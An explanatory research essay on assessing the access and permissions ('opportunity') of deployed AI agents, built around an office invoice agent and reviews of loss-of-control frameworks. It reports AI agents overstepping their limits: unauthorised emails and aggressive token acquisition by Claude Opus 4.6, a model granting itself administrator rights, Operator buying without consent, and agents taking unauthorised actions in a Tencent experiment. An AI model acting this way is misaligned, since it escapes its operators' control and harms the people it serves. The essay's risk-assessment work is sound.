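# Measuring whether deployed AI agents have the opportunity to cause harm

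## Capability, propensity and opportunity in the assessment of AI risk

An AI system has the opportunity to cause harm if its deployment puts a harmful outcome within reach, given the system's access, permissions and surroundings. Researchers have studied two other properties, capability and propensity, for longer. Capability is what a system can do with good prompting and ample resources. Propensity is what it tends to do under real conditions of use. A system needs all three to cause serious harm. For example, a model that can write a convincing fraudulent email, and readily would, cannot defraud anyone if its output never leaves the test machine.

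Opportunity matters most for agents, which are language models that work with tools and take several steps towards a goal without a person prompting each one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, distinguishes agents from earlier generative models by their ability to act, with direct effects on their environment and on the systems they connect to. An agent can therefore carry out a bad idea itself, without a person having to act on it as they would with a chatbot's advice.

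### An office agent and its keys

A firm of forty people might use an agent to deal with supplier invoices. A clerk tells it to chase every invoice that does not match its purchase order. The language model at the centre of the agent can only produce text, so a program around it, called the scaffold, gives it a list of tools. A tool is a function that the agent can call to read, compute or change something outside itself. This agent can search the mailbox, read a spreadsheet, draft an email and send an email. To call a tool, the model writes the tool's name and inputs as a line of structured text. The scaffold runs the function and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then produces the next call. This loop may repeat thirty times before the clerk looks at anything.

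The company that hosts the firm's email requires a program to present a credential before it can access a mailbox. A credential is data that proves to a service which account is acting, such as a password or cryptographic key. The clerk could give the agent her password, but then it could do everything in the mailbox that she can. The usual alternative is an access token. The clerk signs in, the email company shows her the permissions the program is requesting (such as reading or sending messages), and she approves them. The company then issues a long string of characters, which the program attaches to every request. A token normally has an expiry date and limits, such as allowing the program to read messages but not send them. In the common form, the company checks the string but not who presents it, so anyone with a copy can use the token.

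A token's permissions can also be wider than the tools suggest. Suppose the clerk approved sending, but the firm then gave the model only the drafting tool. The token still permits sending, and an agent that can run commands on the machine where it is stored may find it. Agents do sometimes look for such tokens. In its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*, Anthropic described unauthorised emails in rare instances and "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" during internal pilot use.

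The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024, avoids the need to write a separate connection between every agent and every service. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents in a common format. When the agent's software connects, the server sends a list of its tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it takes. The model calls these tools like any others, and the server does the work with the email company or the accounting system, often with its own token. The firm may run the server itself or use one run by another party. In the second case, the tools are third-party tools, and the firm can read the list of them but cannot directly inspect the machine that runs them.

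### Means, motive and opportunity

Detectives and prosecutors have long sorted circumstantial evidence under means, motive and opportunity. These categories help show which suspect could have committed a crime, though they don't define any crime. For example, a bookkeeper who could forge a signature, had debts and kept the key to the cheque drawer is a better suspect than an equally indebted forger who was abroad all year. Capability corresponds roughly to means, and propensity to motive.

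Capability, propensity and opportunity correspond only loosely to a detective's means, motive and opportunity, though. A detective counts a skeleton key among the means, but an agent's nearest equivalent, an access token, belongs to its opportunity, and only the skill of using the token counts as capability. Propensity also requires less than motive does, since an agent can have it without greed or a grudge. According to NDTV, Anthropic attributed the misconduct of Opus 4.6 to the model's pursuit of its assigned objective by any means possible, and said that prompting could correct it. An agent that sends an unauthorised email because doing so finishes the job has a harmful propensity in this sense, and the nearest thing to a motive is the clerk's instruction.

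Criminology has a more useful version of the idea. In 1979 the sociologists Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson proposed routine activity theory, which holds that a predatory crime happens when a motivated offender and a suitable target meet with no capable guardian present. They wanted to explain why burglary and robbery had risen in the United States during the 1960s while many of the social conditions that people blamed for crime were improving. They argued that crime could have risen without any increase in the number of would-be offenders, because more people spent the day away from home, more of them lived alone, and valuable goods such as television sets had become light enough to carry off.

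This applies fairly well to software. If ten thousand firms run the same model, the harm it does can grow without any change to its weights, because the firms connect it to more accounts and check fewer of its actions. Routine activity theory also distinguishes the target from the guardian, which the word "opportunity" tends to lump together. Here the target is the mailbox or payment account, and the guardian is the clerk who approves each outgoing email or the bank's limit on transfers. If an agent can access the firm's bank account but a person strictly checks every payment, the agent has a target but also faces a guardian.

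Psychologists studying how to change people's behaviour arrived at almost the same three headings. In a 2011 paper, Susan Michie, Maartje van Stralen and Robert West traced behaviour to capability, opportunity and motivation. They defined opportunity as everything outside a person that makes the behaviour possible or prompts it.

### How the third component entered AI assessment

Early work on dangerous AI models concentrated on the models themselves. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023) proposed that developers run dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model could, for example, mount a cyberattack, and alignment evaluations, which test whether it is inclined to use such abilities for harm. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues at Apollo Research, a London organisation that evaluates AI models, built on that work in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation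 and Auditing* (2024). They argued that existing audit frameworks put too much weight on the line between training and deployment, which matters for risk only because it imperfectly tracks the affordances available to the system. A system that learns online, for example, may have dangerous access while it is still in training.

By affordances they meant the environmental resources and opportunities for influencing the world that a system has. With that notion in hand they split capability into three sets of behaviours:

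- *Absolute capabilities* are everything the system could do given any hypothetical set of affordances. A chatbot whose weights sit in cold storage is absolutely capable of conversation.
- *Contextual capabilities* are what it could do right now, with the affordances it has. A model that knows how to browse the web, but has no internet connection, is not contextually capable of browsing.
- *Reachable capabilities* are the contextual ones plus whatever becomes possible through affordances that the system could get hold of from where it is. Their example is a model that cannot add two six-digit numbers but can browse to an online calculator.

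Every contextual capability is therefore also reachable, and every reachable capability is also absolute. The invoice agent with only a drafting tool shows why the reachable category is useful. Sending email is not one of its contextual capabilities, but it is a reachable one if the agent can open a file containing a token with permission to send. An assessor who looks only at the list of tools would then wrongly conclude that the agent cannot send email.

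Sharkey and colleagues define propensity as the tendency to express one behaviour over another. They give the example of GPT-3.5, which usually refused to produce harmful content even though it could, as users showed whenever they got round the refusals. They also recommend auditing any decision that expands a system's affordances.

Their notion of an affordance is very broad, however. It covers a system's interfaces and scaffold, the number of people it interacts with, whether it trains online, and its guardrails. These are different kinds of things, so it is easier to examine a single deployed agent using three separate terms. An "affordance" is one resource or channel, such as a browser, a mailbox or a cloud account. A "permission" is an authorisation to use that channel in a given way. An "opportunity" is what the agent's affordances and permissions together allow it to do in its surroundings.

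Eighteen months later the idea appeared in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary instrument that independent experts prepared to help developers meet their duties under the AI Act. The code was published on 10 July 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that it is adequate for that purpose. Its safety chapter requires developers always to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; offensive cyber use; and harmful manipulation. Analysts at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, point out that developers must also look for sources of risk beyond a model's capabilities, namely propensities and affordances. The law firm BCLP gives examples from the chapter's appendix. Capabilities include offensive cyber skill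 and the ability to evade human oversight, while propensities include misalignment with human intent, unreliability, lawlessness and discriminatory bias. In the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues (2025) extend the chapter's assessment to the architecture of the surrounding system, the software that developers may combine with the model, and the computing resources available when it runs.

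The Code therefore includes all three components, but it addresses the companies that provide models, and most of an agent's affordances come from somebody else. The developer of the model inside the invoice agent can anticipate that customers will connect it to mailboxes, but it cannot know that this particular firm approved a token for sending email and left it in a shared folder.

The third component, opportunity, has had several names. Sharkey and colleagues call it "affordances", security engineers often call it "access", and Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, refer to "extrinsic" factors. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, report that Anthropic and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, both framed their 2026 risk reports around means, motive and opportunity.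 That is the closest thing to a shared formula, but no single text seems to have established capability, propensity and opportunity as a set under those names.

Some of this drift probably comes from the word "can". The philosophical paper *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024) illustrates two senses of the word with a baseball example. "Jian can hit a home run" is a claim about a generic ability, while "Jian can hit a home run on the next pitch" is a claim about a particular occasion. Jian keeps the generic ability while he is asleep, but the claim about the next pitch also requires a bat, a pitcher and a place in the batting order. When somebody says that an agent can empty a bank account, it is often unclear which kind of claim they mean, and people who test models will interpret it differently from people who manage accounts.

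### Frameworks that leave opportunity out

Opportunity is not yet a standard part of AI risk assessment. Bengio and colleagues write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that loss of control requires both capabilities and a propensity to use them, and several 2026 research papers consider only those two conditions. In *SysAdmin*, for example, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) write that loss of control requires "both strong capabilities and propensities". They put seven frontier models in charge of an isolated Linux machine, gave them 2,800 administration tasks in total, and looked for cases in which a model took more resources or privileges than its task required. After correcting for errors by the AI judges, they estimated rates of such power-seeking from zero to about 5%, depending on the model.

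The paper treats the context of deployment as the setting in which a propensity shows itself. It varied whether the model was threatened with termination for failing too many tests and whether it was warned that reviewers would look for shortcuts, but it kept the models' access to the machine fixed. That is a sensible way to isolate a propensity, but it means that the 5% applies to a model with that particular access. In one of the warning signs the paper describes, a model creates a read-only account for an auditor, as instructed, but also edits a system file to give itself unlimited administrator rights. A model with the same tendency but only an ordinary user account would get an error message when it tried to edit the file.

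Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 empirical studies against eight properties, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. None of the eight concerns what a system has access to. They deliberately focused on intrinsic factors, noting that Stix and colleagues had turned to extrinsic ones because the intrinsic ones were so poorly understood. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible" on the evidence, and found no study with high external validity, meaning results they could confidently apply to real deployments. Part of this weakness seems likely to come from not accounting for access, since a laboratory scenario has to assume some level of access and real deployments differ enormously in theirs.

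Huang and colleagues do have three factors, but the third is a different one. They break loss of control down into misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and monitoring evasion, score each, and multiply the scores:

$$\text{risk score} = M \times C \times E$$

The factors are multiplied because all the conditions must hold together, and the product is near zero whenever one factor is. But all three factors describe the model, so its overall score is the same whether it sorts invoices for one clerk or administers a bank's servers. Huang and colleagues cite Cohen and Felson as an inspiration. In Cohen and Felson's terms, the score includes the guardian, as the model's skill at getting past one, but omits the target. This omission has some merit for a developer, which releases one model into thousands of settings it cannot inspect and needs a score for comparisons that doesn't depend on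 the setting. Huang and colleagues suggest that developers use the results to think about which deployment contexts a system suits. But the target is the factor that the firm with the invoice agent can do something about.

### Who sets opportunity

Removing a skill from a model or changing its tendencies is mostly work for its developer, and the results are hard to verify. The customer generally has no access to the model's weights, but decides which mailbox the agent gets, whether it may send or only read, whether a person approves outgoing messages, and how much it may spend. In Sharkey and colleagues' terms, a change in affordances alters the model's contextual and reachable capabilities but not its absolute ones. If the firm withdraws the permission to send, the model is as able and as inclined as before to write a plausible request for payment into a new bank account, but it cannot send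 the request through that mailbox. This is less convenient for the firm, because legitimate reminders must also wait for the clerk.

The general rule, which security engineers call least privilege, is that each account gets only the permissions its task requires. Casper and colleagues list it first among ten principles for managing agents. But a firm can only follow the rule if it knows what its agent can access, and that access can be expanded as easily as it can be reduced. A clerk who connects the invoice agent to a new MCP server can give it more opportunity to cause harm in about a minute, without a change of model or a new safety test. Sharkey and colleagues wanted auditors to examine this kind of change.

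## What counts as an opportunity

When a clerk connects the invoice agent to a new MCP server, the agent may gain many opportunities to cause harm or none, so an assessor needs a rule for what counts as an opportunity. The most detailed starting point is a framework that Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at Apollo Research published in November 2025. It describes an AI system's situation in terms of its deployment context, affordances and permissions.

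### Apollo Research's framework

Stix and colleagues designed the framework for loss of control, which broadly means that people can no longer effectively direct or stop an AI system. They exclude mishaps that cost less than about $1.4 billion, a threshold they took from a US government assessment of national risks and adjusted for inflation. A fraudulent payment by the invoice agent would fall far below that threshold. The framework still works for small deployments, and their detailed example is an assistant that manages one person's email inbox.

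They would have preferred a framework based on the model's capabilities and propensities, which they call "intuitive and ideal", but researchers disagree about too much. Nobody has settled which capabilities a system would need to escape control, and the main official lists differ. Researchers also disagree about the components of a given capability, for example whether the danger from systems that replicate and adapt on their own depends on an ability to copy themselves. Thresholds are also unsettled. Anthropic set one of its thresholds at the ability to fully automate the work of its own entry-level remote researchers, while Google DeepMind chose a substantial acceleration of AI progress, and neither company defined its threshold in terms of losing control. There is also no agreed way to assess a system that falls short on each capability but is dangerous because it combines several.

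This argument shows that access is easier to act on today, not that it is better understood. Stix and colleagues offer no threshold for too much access either, and they leave open which affordances and permissions high-stakes uses need. But a deployer can look up much of an agent's access and change it the same day. Their other argument seems stronger, which is that a system can malfunction without a misaligned goal. For example, when users asked GPT-2 and GPT-3 models what a certain rare string of characters referred to, the models explained the word "distribute". Limiting access reduces the damage from such a fault even if the system has no harmful tendency.

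The deployment context combines the intended use of a system with the environment in which it works. A military system that only scans and transliterates archive documents works in the same environment as one that helps select targets, but only the targeting system has a high-stakes context. Stix and colleagues call a context high-stakes if a malfunction there could have severe effects and complexity or lack of time to respond could let it cascade. Their initial list of such contexts is critical national infrastructure, the military, and AI research and development. They recommend first deciding whether a context is high-stakes and then, in either case, examining how a failure could spread through connected systems, including ordinary software. They would reject some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, regardless of the benefits and safeguards.

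Affordances, as Sharkey and colleagues define them, include internet access, running code and prompting other AI systems. For each affordance, a deployer should establish whether the task requires it, consider every action it could enable, and use permissions to block as many harmful actions as feasible. Considering every action is realistic for a calendar, but probably not for a web browser. The deployer should also consider that a future system might manipulate a poorly informed user into granting it more affordances.

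Permissions authorise a system to exercise its capabilities through its affordances. Stix and colleagues recommend applying least privilege and weighing the benefits of each permission against the human oversight it removes. For example, an agent permitted to run arbitrary code can do so without its user knowing. The warning about manipulation also applies to permissions.

A social media site illustrates the difference between affordances and permissions. A system may be able to open the site and read posts but lack permission to publish, or it may have permission to publish but no way to reach the site. It cannot post in either case. In the first case, somebody would have to decide to let it post. In the second, it would need only a web connection, which somebody might provide for an unrelated reason without remembering that the system has permission to publish.

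The framework is less clear about what it takes to withhold a permission. Stix and colleagues describe permissions both as what a system is authorised to do and as what its developers enable it to do, and these can differ. In one case they mention, a user asked OpenAI's Operator agent only to find the cheapest option, and the agent made the purchase without asking, although OpenAI had trained it to request consent before irreversible actions. Operator was able to buy without being authorised to. Training and instructions change an agent's propensity, but the agent loses the opportunity only if something outside the model, such as the shop or the payment service, refuses the request.

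Terminology also varies between frameworks. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), which proposes a way to govern agents inside organisations, classifies an agent's components and design as affordances, but running code and altering permissions as capabilities. Stix and colleagues would call authorisation to run code a permission. An assessor who combines the two schemes could easily count the same fact twice, or treat the power to alter permissions as a property of the model even though the firm could withdraw it.

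### The factors in the International AI Safety Report

Three months after Apollo's paper, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) used its ideas in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In the chapter on loss of control, they add a third condition to capability and propensity: people must deploy the system where it has, or can gain, the access and opportunity to cause harm. They then list three features of the deployment environment:

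- *Criticality* is the importance of the systems and processes that the AI interacts with, such as energy grids, financial systems and cloud platforms.
- *Access* is the set of resources and channels through which the AI can affect the world.
- *Permissions* are its authorisations to take specific actions, such as running code, making a payment or opening an online account.

The close agreement with Apollo's framework is weak evidence for either list, because the chapter cites Apollo's paper as its source for the factors and Charlotte Stix contributed to both publications. The differences are more informative. Criticality is narrower than deployment context, and it mostly determines how bad an outcome would be. For example, an agent that can only read a power grid's status page interacts with a highly critical system but has very little opportunity to damage it. Bengio and colleagues define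 access broadly enough to include a chatbot's conversations with its users. They also include access that the system "can gain" but does not have yet, which is similar to what Sharkey and colleagues call reachable capabilities.

An assessor could fill in all three factors for the invoice agent and still not know whether the agent could redirect a supplier's payment. Finding this out requires a test for particular outcomes.

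### A working definition

An outcome is an opportunity for an agent if some sequence of available actions leads to it within a stated time, budget and level of skill. If $D$ is the deployment, including the agent's affordances, permissions and surroundings, then its opportunities are the set

$$O(D;\,T,B,K)=\{x : \text{some sequence of actions available in } D \text{ leads to } x \text{ within } T, B, K\}$$

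where $T$ is the time, $B$ the budget and $K$ the level of skill. Raising any of these limits can add outcomes to the set but never removes one. The set includes good outcomes as well as bad ones, because reminding a supplier about an invoice and sending the same supplier a forged one may require the same tools. Deciding which outcomes are harmful, and how harmful, is a separate task, for which criticality and deployment context are useful.

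The definition refers to a sequence of actions because an agent's first action is rarely the harmful one. One action can make others available. For example, the invoice agent with only a drafting tool might find a token that allows sending.

An action is available if it works when the agent tries it, whether or not anyone permitted it. Operator's purchase was therefore available. Security researchers distinguish permission, which somebody grants, from authority, which covers all the effects an agent can cause. This definition of availability is based on authority.

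Without limits on time and budget, almost everything would count as an opportunity. Suppose that the firm keeps its payroll in an encrypted file, and the agent can copy the file and guess the key. With unlimited guesses, it would eventually open the file. If the key is a four-digit PIN, an agent that tries one per second would get through all 10,000 possibilities in under three hours. If the key is a random 128-bit string, there are about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ possibilities, and trying them all would take around $10^{22}$ years even at a billion guesses per second. Under a time limit of one working day, only the PIN-protected file counts. The budget matters when the agent can pay for more speed. At one guess per second per machine, trying every eight-digit PIN would take about three years on one machine, but little more than a day on a thousand rented ones.

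The limit on skill excludes sequences of actions that nobody could realistically find. An agent with a command line can type any text, and some text would probably exploit an undiscovered flaw in the firm's software. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task when it "tried". Similarly, the assessor can name a reference operator, such as a competent system administrator, and count an outcome if that operator would reliably achieve it from the agent's position.

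The assessor could use the agent's own skill instead, but then the result would apply to only one model. Apollo's framework also depends on the agent's skill, since its checklist covers which behaviours an affordance unlocks "given the AI system capabilities". Stix and colleagues therefore recommend reassessing when a more capable model replaces the old one. If the assessor uses a stated level of skill, the firm can check whether the new model exceeds that level and repeat the work only if it does.

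### Hard cases

If the invoice agent has had permission to delete emails for a year and has never used it, deletion is still an opportunity, because it takes only one action. The lack of deletions is evidence about the agent's propensity or about what its task requires. The assistant in Apollo's inbox example also has permission to delete emails. Stix and colleagues consider that permission unnecessary, because archiving is enough to tidy an inbox and lets the user recover messages. If an agent has a permission but no channel to exercise it, such as permission to post on a site it cannot reach, the permission is an opportunity only if the agent could obtain the channel within the limits.

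Approval by a person is harder to classify. Suppose the invoice agent can send an email only after the clerk clicks "approve". Her click is part of the agent's surroundings, like the bank's response to a transfer request, and not one of the agent's actions. If she always clicks, the agent can get an email sent by drafting it and requesting approval, so sending is an opportunity, and the click only adds a delay and a record of who approved. If she reads each message and stops the bad ones, the agent can send ordinary reminders but not a forged payment request. The software's settings are the same in both cases. Bengio and colleagues report growing evidence of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, in tasks that people do with generative AI. It would therefore be unwise to assume that the clerk reads every message.

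Most clerks are somewhere in between. If this one catches nine bad requests in ten, independently each time, an agent that makes twenty has an 88% chance of getting at least one through ($1 - 0.9^{20}$). In practice she would probably become suspicious after catching the first, so the true chance may be much lower. But an assessor who treats the outcome as out of reach should state how many attempts they assume the agent will make.

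Read-only access to secrets can enable harm even though reading changes nothing. If the secret is a password, an agent that can read it can also do whatever the password allows, provided that it has a way to use it. If the secret is confidential information, the agent needs a way to disclose it, and nearly every agent has one because it reports to a user. For example, an agent that can read everyone's salaries can disclose them to a clerk who has no right to see them. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) treats what an agent can observe as a separate part of its deployment, alongside its tools and permissions. Stix and colleagues suggest limiting what their inbox assistant can observe. It could see which hours in a calendar are free but not the appointments, and the current email thread but not the rest of the inbox.

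One minute of access can also be enough to cause harm. If the email service accepts ten requests per second, a program can read 600 messages in that minute. It could also create a rule that forwards all future mail to an outside address. Creating the rule might take a single request, and the rule would keep working after the access expired. In their discussion of how persistent a loss of control can be, Stix and colleagues distinguish between preventing a system from taking further harmful actions and interrupting a harmful process it has already started. An expiry time helps only with the first. The time limit in the working definition should therefore apply to the agent's actions, and the assessor should count effects that occur later.

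Some permissions are harmless separately but dangerous together. An assistant that can read its user's files but can contact nobody else cannot leak them. An assistant that can send emails but cannot read any files has much less to leak. With both permissions, it can attach any file on the device to a message. If $O(P)$ stands for the opportunities that a set of permissions $P$ creates in a given deployment, then

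$$O(P \cup Q) \supseteq O(P) \cup O(Q)$$

and the left side is often larger. Stix and colleagues identify this combination in their inbox example and suggest several ways to break it, such as limiting the assistant to a folder that only the user can add files to, or having the user attach files by hand. But their checklist mostly covers affordances and permissions one at a time, and a reviewer who follows it mechanically could miss a dangerous pair. Checking every combination is not realistic either. An agent with 20 permissions has 190 pairs of them and more than a million combinations altogether. It is more practical to start from a harmful outcome and look for permissions that would complete a path to it.

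A text-only model can affect the world if its user follows its advice. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019) considers limiting regulation to systems that can make automated decisions, which would exclude systems that only make suggestions and leave the final decision to people. That criterion would seem to exempt the invoice agent whose clerk approves everything, although it has nearly the same effects as an agent that needs no approval. Bengio and colleagues, by contrast, count conversation with users as a form of access.

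Under the working definition, a chatbot's only action is writing text, and the user's conduct is part of its surroundings. A user who pastes every suggested command into a terminal without reading it gives the chatbot roughly the same opportunities as an agent with a command line, only more slowly. Without some limit, anything that any user could be talked into would count as an opportunity for every chatbot, and the term would no longer distinguish one deployment from another. A reasonable compromise is to keep one list of outcomes that need no further human act and another of outcomes that depend on a person, each with the assumed behaviour written beside it. The firm can test whether its clerk approves whatever she sees, but it can hardly test whether some customer somewhere will follow bad advice, so an entry that depends on the customer deserves much less confidence.

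### Two weaknesses of the framework

People can also expand an agent's access, which Stix and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness of their framework. They think much more advanced systems may persuade or compel people to grant more affordances and permissions, or may get around restrictions in ways nobody can currently foresee. The inbox example involves a mild version of this problem, because the deployer has to decide whether the assistant may ask its user for further permissions, such as searching past emails for context. These requests make the assistant more useful, but users may accept them without considering the consequences. If a user accepts nearly every request, whatever the new permission would allow already counts under the working definition, because the agent only has to ask.

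They also worry that restrictions make a system less useful. An assistant that sees only the current email thread cannot answer a question about last month's order, and a user who attaches every file by hand is still doing part of the job. Stix and colleagues expect the incentives for broad access to grow as systems become better at complex work, including in high-stakes contexts, and they doubt that the framework will be enough in the long run. Bengio and colleagues describe similar pressure on deployers to cut back on safeguards, such as limited permissions, when these are costly or slow to develop. Access can therefore expand without any manipulation by an AI. *The Loss of Control Playbook* describes a human-led route to a dangerous level of access, which begins when developers and deployers grant it deliberately, perhaps because they underestimate the risk or put short-term gains first.

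## Whether opportunity can be measured separately from capability and propensity

A firm would save itself a lot of work if it could measure the invoice agent's opportunities without knowing much about the model. It would look up the agent's accounts, work out the worst outcome they allow, and keep using the result after the developer replaced the model. The case for thinking this possible is a short argument:

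1. An agent causes harm only by acting.
2. It can act on something only if it has access to it.
3. The firm that deploys the agent sets its access and can record it.
4. The record therefore gives an upper limit on the harm, whatever the model can do or tends to do.

The limit tells us how large the worst outcome could be, not how likely it is. If the agent can pay from an account that holds $20,000 and has no overdraft, it can lose at most $20,000 through that account, and it may never lose anything. A low limit is therefore reassuring, but a high one does little to help predict what will happen. The argument needs no estimate of propensity, because it assumes an agent that would try anything. Whether it needs an estimate of capability depends mostly on the claim about the firm's record.

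### Whether harm needs an action, and an action needs access

Agents can also do harm by failing to act. Suppose the firm stops checking invoices by hand because the agent flags suspicious ones. A fraudster sends a forged invoice, the agent doesn't flag it, and the firm pays. The agent made no harmful use of its access, and an agent with read-only permissions could have failed in the same way.

The argument still holds if doing nothing counts as one of the sequences of actions in the working definition of opportunity. An outcome that follows from the agent doing nothing is then also an opportunity. An assessor will find the evidence for it in the firm's routines, particularly in what people have stopped doing since the agent arrived, and not in a list of permissions.

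An action requires access almost by definition. Stix and colleagues give the example of an agent that has access to create cloud accounts and manage credentials. It could use that access to allocate itself resources or raise its own privileges, and without it the agent could do neither, however skilled it was. In their account, a system's capabilities have some absolute limit, and its affordances partly determine how close it gets to that limit. But access has to be defined broadly for every action to require it. If a clerk forwards whatever the agent drafts, for example, the agent must count as having access to the recipients.

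Some definitions make separate measurement impossible. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* defines capabilities as the actions that a system can execute by itself over the tools and resources it has access to. On that definition, withdrawing a permission reduces the agent's capability, so opportunity is counted as part of capability. Defining capabilities as actions is useful in practice because a list of actions is more informative than a list of tools. For example, a single MCP server for GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, lets an agent both read proposed changes and commit new code. But a firm also needs separate terms for capability and opportunity so it can tell whether its risk changed because the developer released a better model or because a clerk approved another permission.

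Philosophers have faced the same problem with human abilities. Some distinguish a narrow ability, which is skill alone, from a wide one, which also requires circumstances that allow its use. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* notes that this distinction is closely related to its own between generic and specific capabilities. An access audit examines the circumstances that a wide ability requires in addition to skill.

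### Access that nobody recorded

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the firm sets and records the agent's access. An agent can find access that nobody recorded, such as a token in a shared folder. It can also obtain money and buy access, ask for it, or be given wider permissions by a clerk after some months of good work. A more capable agent will generally do better at all of these. A weak model might read the file containing the token without recognising it as a credential, while a stronger one would recognise it and work out which service accepts it. In its report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic says it saw the model acquire authentication tokens during internal use.

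Sharkey and colleagues describe absolute capabilities and available affordances as "orthogonal", and recommend more auditing as either increases. The two are separate at any single moment, but they become linked over time once an agent starts work, because its reachable capabilities depend on which further affordances it can obtain, and that depends partly on its skill.

Access can also increase skill. Sharkey and colleagues describe a model that cannot carry out cyberattacks by itself but may gain some ability to do so when its prompt includes documentation for attack software. Similarly, an agent that can search the web or the firm's technical manuals may be more skilled when deployed than the same model was when tested without that access.

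So the record doesn't limit the harm "whatever the model can do", but it still limits the harm regardless of what the model tends to do, provided the assessor has counted the access an agent would find if it looked. For example, an agent that never opens the shared folder has the same opportunities as one that searches it every morning.

### Opportunity as a function of skill

An assessor can respond to this objection by reporting the upper limit at several skill levels instead of just one. The working definition already includes a skill level, $K$, so the assessor only has to repeat the assessment with reference operators of different skill.

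Suppose that the firm has a second agent, which reimburses staff expenses from a prepaid card and runs on a separate machine. The assessor estimates the largest loss that each agent could cause in a day:

| Level of skill | Invoice agent | Expenses agent |
|---|---|---|
| Uses only the tools it is offered | $0 | $2,000 |
| Competent system administrator | $400,000 | $2,000 |
| Professional intruder | $400,000 | $50,000 |

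At the lowest level, the invoice agent can't cause a loss, because it has only a drafting tool and the clerk reads every draft. An administrator in its position would find the token that permits sending, and could then email the firm's bookkeeper new bank details for a large supplier. The expenses agent can spend all the money on its card at any level, but only an intruder could reach anything else from its machine.

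At the lowest skill level, the invoice agent appears safer than the expenses agent, but at the next level it is 200 times as dangerous. Any single figure would hide one of these facts. In the table, the expenses agent's limit is the same for a beginner and an administrator, so the firm needs only a rough idea of the model's skill. The invoice agent's limit differs by $400,000 between those two levels, so the firm needs to know the model's skill precisely.

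This solution makes the audit depend on capability tests, because someone has to decide which row applies to the model in use. Those tests are not very good. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), the previous year's edition of the research agenda by Casper and colleagues, warned that tests could not yet rule out a given harmful capability, and that developers and users often discover unexpected capabilities after deployment.

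There is also little evidence on the capabilities that matter for finding unrecorded access. Uuk and colleagues found only two studies of autonomous replication that met their criteria, and the two had conflicting results. Their review covers systems available up to mid-2025, about a generation behind the best ones. They also suggest that researchers may never be able to run a fully realistic test of the most dangerous properties responsibly. An auditor could face this problem with the bottom row of the table, because a realistic test of whether an agent can break into a bank would involve letting it try to break into a real one.

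Capability tests also pick up propensity by accident. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) proposes a way to measure the two separately. The usual models of test performance assume that more of a trait always helps, but too much or too little of a propensity can be equally damaging. In one example, a system chooses between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. Reckless and excessively cautious systems both do badly, so success rises to a plateau and then falls as risk aversion increases. The paper includes new benchmarks for four propensities: risk aversion, introversion, a preference for red over blue, and ultracrepidarianism (the habit of giving opinions on subjects one knows nothing about). Differences in these propensities led to predictable differences in performance between systems with similar capabilities.

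In an access audit, a model could therefore fail a test of finding credentials because it was cautious, and the assessor would then put it in too low a row. If different instructions later made it less cautious, it could find credentials that the assessor had assumed it couldn't. Tests mostly err by underestimating capability, since a model can do at least what it did in the test. It therefore seems sensible to use a row above the one that the test results indicate, or to change the deployment until the neighbouring rows show the same figure. It also helps to follow Sharkey and colleagues' advice on staged deployment, which is that evaluators should estimate a system's absolute capabilities before anybody gives it very large affordances, because errors in the estimate are more serious once the system has that access.

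### An experiment that varied opportunity

At Tencent's Zhuque Lab, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, tested what agents do when their opportunities change and their task stays the same. They gave agents ordinary jobs in a simulated workplace and switched three conditions on or off independently:

- *Goal pressure* adds urgency to the instructions, such as an imminent release date or storage that is nearly full.
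- *Constraint degradation* removes the operator's prohibitions from the text that the model sees. Agents on long tasks accumulate more text than a model can take in, so the scaffold periodically replaces the history with a summary. In this condition the summary keeps the goal and the progress so far but omits what the operator prohibited.
- *Unsafe opportunity* makes a tool for an unauthorised action available once the agent has completed the permitted steps. The agent never needs this tool, because a permitted course of action remains open throughout.

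The operator's actual rules were the same in every condition. A run counted as loss of control if an unauthorised action changed the simulated environment. Considering such an action, or attempting one that the system blocked, didn't count. This threshold is far lower than the one Stix and colleagues use. In one run that counted, an agent deleted three emails.

The 16 kinds of work ranged from sorting a mailbox and arranging meetings to placing orders, refunding customers, recovering cloud services and granting staff access to systems. The main study used six of them with five models: GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash, MiniMax M2.7, Hy4 Preview and GLM-5.3 Flash. Each model did each kind of work five times under all eight combinations of conditions, which makes $6 \times 5 \times 5 \times 8 = 1{,}200$ runs. Averaged over the two levels of pressure, with 300 runs behind each figure, the rates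 of loss of control were:

| | No unsafe opportunity | Unsafe opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints intact | 0% | 9.33% |
| Constraints degraded | 0% | 55% |

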